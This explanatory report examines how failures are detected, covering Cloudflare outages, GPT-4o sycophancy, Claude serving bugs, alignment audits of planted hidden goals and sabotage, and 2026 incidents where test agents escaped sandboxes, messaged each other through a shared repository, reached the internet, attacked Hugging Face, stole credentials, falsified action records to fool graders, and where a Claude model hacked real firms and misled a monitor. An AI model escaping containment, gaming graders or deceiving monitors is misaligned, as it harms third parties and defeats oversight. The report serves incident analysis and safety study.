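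To do this they used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. It had worked in earlier incidents, but they had never used it on this type of rule. Doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years in the older traffic software. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, and they reversed the change 21 minutes later.

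The newer traffic software, which had crashed in November, handled this change without error. The two versions had different weaknesses, but each customer's traffic ran through only one of them, so neither could take over when the other failed.

Urgency doesn't fully explain why the engineers skipped the stages. They released the urgent protection gradually, but they changed a tool with no effect on customers everywhere at once. That change probably seemed too minor to need the same care. In *Code Orange*, published two weeks later, Cloudflare acknowledged that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

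### Cloudflare's programme to make failures smaller

Cloudflare named its response "Code Orange: Fail Small", put it ahead of all other work, and reported in May 2026 that it was complete. The main product of this project is Snapstone, a system that packages a data file or settings change and releases it in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Engineers can add any kind of configuration to Snapstone without predicting how it might fail. Most internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

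The company has set its systems to use the last good configuration where possible, and otherwise to fail open or closed depending on the service. It also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One of these services had more than 50 releases in a week, so staged releases can still be frequent. In April more than 200 staff practised using emergency access to internal tools.

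Other parts of the programme address the specific mistakes of 2025. For example, a new coding rule bans the command that made the software crash in November, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks the rule. Cloudflare says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem. That is plausible, but it concerns a failure the company has already studied.

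An outage on 20 February 2026, while the programme was still under way, came closer to a real test. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were automating the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that specified this blank, so the server returned every block and the program started deleting them.

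The tests had missed this because they covered customers making changes themselves, not a program acting on its own. Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, in the 50 minutes before an engineer found the program and stopped it. The other customers kept their service because the program worked through the list gradually. At that pace, it would have taken a little over three hours to get through the whole list.

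Stopping the program did not restore what it had deleted. Some customers could reactivate their addresses themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost other settings, and engineers had to restore them. According to the published timeline, they finished just over five hours after the outage began, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes. The system that would have made recovery much faster was not ready yet.

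Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker that stops deletions when they happen too fast or too broadly. At the pace of the February outage, a breaker set to 50 deletions would have stopped the program after a little over two minutes, whatever had gone wrong with the request. It would also interrupt a legitimate large deletion until someone approved it.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that work intended to improve reliability contributed to the outage. He thinks some of this risk is unavoidable, because a weakness the company knows about remains until the repair is finished.

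### Faults that pass the early stages

A staged rollout helps only if the fault shows up in the measures before the release reaches everyone. That did not happen in January 2026 with Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service, which looks up the internet addresses of websites. Neuteboom's *What came first* describes a change that saved memory but also altered the order of the records in some replies. Most programs ignore the order, but a common Linux function treated the reordered replies as empty, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly.

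The change spent four weeks in Cloudflare's test environment. It then took about 18 hours to reach 90% of the servers, and Cloudflare didn't declare an incident until 39 minutes later. The servers' own measures may have looked normal, because their replies still contained all the right records and the failures happened in other people's equipment. Cloudflare had no test for the order of the records because the 1987 technical standard was ambiguous about whether order mattered.

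Rare failures can also go unnoticed among ordinary ones. Suppose a company has 10 million machines, and one in 1,000 crashes in any given hour for unrelated reasons. If an update first goes to 100,000 machines, about 100 of them will crash each hour anyway, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by 10. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 each hour adds only about 10 more, which nobody could reliably notice. After a full release, it adds 1,000 crashes an hour to the usual 10,000, which typically varies by only about 100, so the problem becomes obvious only when every customer has the update. Larger early stages or longer waits would reveal it sooner, but larger stages would expose more machines to a severe fault, and longer waits would delay the release.

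Delay matters most for security updates, since attackers can exploit a flaw on every machine that is still waiting. Suppose the same company releases an update to 1% of its machines, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with an hour between stages. If attackers break into one unprotected machine in a million each hour, the delay allows about 24 break-ins. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 would crash every machine that received it. Releasing to everyone at once would cause an average of 10,000 crashes per update, compared with 100 if the first stage always caught the fault, so the delay is clearly justified.

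If attackers break into one unprotected machine in 1,000 each hour, the same delay allows about 24,000 break-ins, and a break-in may do far more harm than a crash. That is a reason to skip the stages, but the company could instead shorten each wait to five minutes. This would reduce break-ins to about 2,000 and still leave time to notice a fault that crashes machines almost immediately.

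## Chatbot faults that users noticed before the tests did

A chatbot can get much worse without producing the errors a crashing server would, because it still answers every message in fluent sentences. Users noticed two such problems in 2025. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with people far too readily, after a trial in which users had seemed to like it. That summer, three bugs made some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse, and the company's tests did not reveal the problem.

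### A model that agreed too much

OpenAI regularly retrains the models behind ChatGPT to produce responses that score highly on several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of helping them. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

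Before the release, OpenAI reviewed the model in several ways:

1. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed sets of problems that covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
2. In expert hands-on testing, experienced staff talked to the model at length to see how it behaved. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
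3. In safety evaluations, it checked mainly whether the model would help malicious users, and how it answered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. It also had tests for problems like deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.
4. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model.

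OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. The testers had no measurements and had not identified the problem, while the numbers were positive, so OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The positive A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings and the training had just rewarded the model for earning them. If people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, that bias distorts both the training and the test, which is a common-cause failure. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts deserved extra weight even though there were few testers.

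OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, also discouraged sycophancy. But no release test measured it. This version was more sycophantic than OpenAI expected, and a specific test might have revealed that in advance.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout would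 have exposed fewer of them to the fault, but OpenAI would still have missed it if it had watched only the ratings that had looked good in the trial.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. For some releases, it also planned an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. The sycophancy tests check for one known failure, but acting on testers' doubts could also help with a failure that nobody has named. It is harder to judge how often this would block good updates, because OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

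### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

At Anthropic, the models themselves had not changed. The faults were in the systems that run them. Anthropic's post-mortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three bugs:

- A routing bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
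- A corruption bug began on 25 August. Misconfigured servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- A compiler bug appeared at about the same time. When the system chose the next piece of text, it sometimes dropped the most probable option. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

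About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation usually went there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. The other two bugs produced different symptoms on different models, and the complaints did not seem to have a single cause.

Anthropic corrected the corruption bug on 2 September, after eight days. It fixed the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began and six days after complaints jumped. It did not undo the compiler bug on one of the affected models until 12 September, and the last of the routing fixes reached customers on 18 September.

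Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. Anthropic also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served customers, so a test could easily miss a routing fault.

Even a test on the live system could have missed the routing bug in its first weeks. Suppose Anthropic had sent the live system 1,000 questions, and the model normally got 80% right but only 60% when a request went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, far less than the typical chance variation of 1.3 points. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points, enough to suggest a problem.

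Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems, so staff did not immediately link the jump in complaints on 29 August to the traffic change made that day. Users' reports were still essential. On its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

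Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on live systems and build better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. A unit test would have more directly checked the step that chose the next piece of text. It might still have missed the compiler bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

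### Another set of complaints in 2026

In spring 2026, users again noticed faults before the tests did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked. The other two changes had unintended effects.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so as Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which made Claude worse at coding.

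The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff used a different build from the public one. When they did try public builds, an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, which few tests would imitate. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

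The instruction about length had passed weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic also had two of its models review the code that contained the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to give the models. In normal use, a model would have to find the bug among many harmless changes without raising too many false alarms.

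InfoQ (2026) describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads files, edits them or runs programs. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

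### Tests, ratings, testers and complaints

Fixed tests did poorly in all these cases, although a broader set eventually caught the harm from the length instruction. Such tests are easy to repeat and give fairly consistent results when nothing has changed, but they cover only what someone chose to measure. User ratings cover a much wider range of situations, but they failed for GPT-4o because what users liked in the moment was not always good for them.

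People using unstructured judgement noticed the problem with GPT-4o before release, when a warning was most useful. This kind of judgement did not help with the reasoning bug in Claude Code, because staff were not using the same product in the same way as customers. User reports came from the real product, but only after people had received bad answers, and they were mixed with other complaints.

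Measurements can confirm what people notice, as a harmless example from OpenAI shows. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and the company started checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check, which found that use of the word had risen by 175%.

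The habit became more common in later models, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to ordinary answers. The mentions were easy to count once someone thought to do so, but OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so that model developed the habit too.

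### Auditing models with planted flaws

Alignment audits are a more organised version of hands-on testing, in which people or AI agents search a model for unwanted behaviour of any kind. Researchers measure how well audits work by running blind auditing exercises, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another looks for it without being told what it is.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that investigated a model with a hidden goal, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity. The agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it settled too early on a wrong explanation. Pooling the findings of many copies run in parallel raised this to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but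 a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 language model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained all of them to be less likely to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

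These figures are somewhat generous, because a real auditor would not know which of the ten guesses to believe. Success also varied widely between flaws. The agent reliably found flattery, which appeared in ordinary answers, but with conversation alone it found deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. Giving it transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, raised that count to 41 of 64 but lowered its success rate across all behaviours to 30.9%.

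How a flaw got into the model also mattered. When models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Its advantage largely disappeared when the models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. A flaw that arises by accident may resemble neither kind, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance of finding one.

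Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. For example, if 10 transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04. The human auditor instead read some of the highest-scoring transcripts. Those rated high for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful, which suggests that strange behaviour can be worth investigating even when nobody knows what is wrong.

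This was easier than finding an unforeseen flaw, because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it. Someone also had to think of the flaw before planting it, as with any held-out failure. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble those in real models.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour, even when an auditor does not know what triggers it. The method has so far worked in controlled settings, and the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

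### Searching real conversations

Conversations with real users contain failures that nobody planted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. The models had no list of faults to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows.

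Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Selecting them narrows the search, but most could still be free of violations. If the usual rate were 1%, for instance, about 98% of the selected conversations would contain none. The method also seems poorly suited to finding sycophancy, since a flattering chatbot may improve a user's mood while giving them bad advice.

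*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a program that summarises the actions in two groups of AI agents' transcripts and looks for kinds of behaviour that are more common in one group, without relying on any particular signal. A person then decides whether a difference matters. This comparison could reveal a new behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, but not one that is equally common in both groups.

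These searches need transcripts of the model's behaviour, which usually means people have already used it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a way to search earlier. They took conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply from each and had the unreleased model write a new one. Automated auditors then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying conversations also made it harder for the model to tell it was being tested. A detector recognised about 99% or more of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the replayed conversations.

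In a retrospective trial, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. OpenAI had missed this before releasing the model. The result is promising but rests on one fairly common fault, because the researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT releases they studied.

Predicting how often a fault will occur is harder. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated system and the real one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they were more accurate where the rates changed substantially.

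Finding rare failures takes very large samples. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result is good evidence against new faults at least that common, if their assumption is right. But a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

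Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by the company's own staff had exposed new failures in a model built for long-running tasks, which existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access while it built new evaluations.

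## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

The chatbot faults were hard to trace because their signs were faint, but in 2026 OpenAI had much clearer signs of a more dangerous problem. Its staff and security tools detected several times that AI agents were getting around the limits of their test environment. The tests continued, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents it had not noticed at the time, in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems.

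### Notes in a shared repository

Before OpenAI releases its models, it tests how well they can hack to learn what safeguards they need. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI ran on its own network and many agents shared.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes training tasks that agents could not complete as intended because they could not reach the files they needed. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the repository asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the repository became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, which they were forbidden to access. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the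 message board and also saw some of the internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the repository. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Investigators traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

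Late on 4 July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that an intruder had administrator control, so they took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. Rebuilding the repository also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness just after midnight UTC and had a new message board by the following afternoon.

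### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

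Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would also check their method. According to METR, most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

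Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but METR found that the attack had largely subsided by then. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it, so nobody can credit a particular safeguard with the decline in activity.

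Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It said an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but that it did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the repository's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the security tool itself, and took control of machines outside their sandboxes. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation,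 which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Seeing a sign, understanding it and stopping the test

A warning prevents harm only if someone understands it and has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's timeline separates these steps unusually clearly.

| Date | Sign | How staff understood it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
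| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board and the internet | They did not yet see the wider implications | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning | Agents in a hacking test were causing it | The test continued |
| 4–5 July | The repository crashed | An intruder had administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI's data might be at risk | OpenAI made enquiries as a customer |
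| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Agents in a hacking test were misbehaving | Responders began stopping the test |

The team's observation in May came more than six weeks before the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. The investigators in June had also identified the message board and the test behind it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the crash as a security breach with a particular cause, and removed that cause. As with the relief valves before Three Mile Island, people in one place already knew about a danger that people elsewhere were not considering.

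The missing information mattered because erasing the board removed the messages without changing the model's tendency to look for other agents. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, and its later review found that agents' more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with one another, had increased over one of the training runs.

OpenAI's report does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June. The traffic may have seemed less alarming because it came from agents in a hacking test, which are supposed to attack things. Anomaly detection is similarly difficult when the legitimate work being monitored includes behaviour that would be suspicious elsewhere. Senior staff may also have been harder to consult, since this alert and the two in July all came at weekends.

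OpenAI could have stopped the June run with little loss and without putting anyone in danger, whereas a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance. That is a good reason to stop an internal test on weaker evidence than would justify stopping a car. But stopping the June run would not have been enough, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI started in July. Staff would also have had to keep the tests off until they understood why the agents were communicating.

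### Agents that asked one another for permission

METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

Several agents asked other agents before acting, much as an uncertain agent is meant to ask its mentor. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. METR describes an agent that announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Sometimes the answer was more cautious, as when one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and another refused.

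The theorems about asking for help assume a safe mentor. Most of these agents were copies of the same model doing the same kind of task, so an agent with doubts was likely to get its answer from another agent that had the same reasons for continuing. Asking for help is a much weaker safeguard if the agent can choose whom to ask.

The agents also rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find and use the board. Plaut's experiments suggest that clear permission to quit can make language models safer. OpenAI is now expanding a similar approach in training, using graders that reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. This could help with many kinds of failure, because designers don't have to predict what an agent would otherwise do to finish an impossible task.

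### The safeguards that were switched off

The tests ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses elsewhere:

- classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests
- the instructions and surrounding software that steer models in OpenAI's products
- auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them
- chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated monitor reads an agent's written reasoning along with its actions.

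OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the classifiers, because with them on, a test would measure how much hacking the classifiers allowed rather than how much the model could do. This reason applies less to chain-of-thought monitoring, since a monitor that only reads and raises alerts need not limit the agent's abilities. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

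Containment therefore depended mainly on the sandboxes, the network controls and the security tools. The repository weakened all three layers at once because multiple sandboxes relied on it. Agents used it to reach one another and the internet.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It supports this with tests it ran afterwards, some of them preliminary, and some results are stronger evidence than others.

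The classifiers would have flagged the agents' responses in ExploitGym. But the whole test consists of hacking, so a working classifier should flag agents that stay within their assigned task as well as agents that attack Hugging Face. Blocking both would be fine in a product but would end a hacking test. If the classifiers had instead raised an alarm for both, staff could not have used it to identify the runs that had escaped. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, although it did not set out to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

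The product instructions and software made a bigger difference to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that the instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If each of the 700 attackers had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. But the agents influenced one another, so the real effect could have been larger or smaller. So few agents might never have organised the attack, but a single agent could still have found a way in and shared it.

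Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. In a product, it can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it. A test with thousands of unattended agents has no user to confirm actions, so auto-review would help only if it blocked them automatically or if staff could answer quickly.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the tests. But the alert of 27 June had already given staff two weeks' warning, so a page would have helped only if the people who received it had made a different decision.

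After learning what had happened, OpenAI also improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour and used the improved versions to review old runs. If the current monitors benefited from the same work, their success is partly due to hindsight. OpenAI's account gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, which matters a great deal when real escapes are rare. The evidence makes it plausible that the missing safeguards would have raised an alarm, but not that they would have prevented the attack.

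### Four incidents in Anthropic's old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

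- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
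- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the target was real.

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

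Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, a task that would have taken one person more than 17 years at one transcript a minute without a break. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

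Finding all four incidents was a useful check, but four are too few to establish a low miss rate. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it began the larger search, so they were a poor test of whether the search would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

A search of old records comes too late to protect the victims, but investigators can repeat it whenever they learn what to look for. The search depends on reliable records. In the OpenAI incident, METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated grader, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and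 monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

### The same transcript, read twice

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of its records. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete their tasks.

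Researchers got much of the new evidence by restarting the models partway through the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop had first looked encouraging, but the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

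Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic tested several safeguards on the three incidents from July:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude's autonomous actions in products | Would have blocked two |
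| New monitors that read the reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

The last kind of monitor failed to flag Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and so concluded that there was no real harm. This was a common-cause failure, since the same false conclusion misled both the model and the monitor. It is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's results, because many of OpenAI's agents wrote openly that they were cheating or attacking a third party, which is the easiest case for a monitor that reads reasoning.

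Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The new test covers a known failure, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

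### What outsiders noticed

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected an attack without outside help. It cut off the agents and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. It did not need to know who was attacking or why, because it could see the effects on its own servers. Identifying the source took longer and required evidence from both companies.

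PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, without needing to identify its author as an AI model. By then, 15 systems had installed it.

When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had been in touch with two of the three affected organisations. Neither had detected the activity, even though Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A company therefore cannot assume that the people its agents harm will tell it.

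The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Pauses and a faster way to stop

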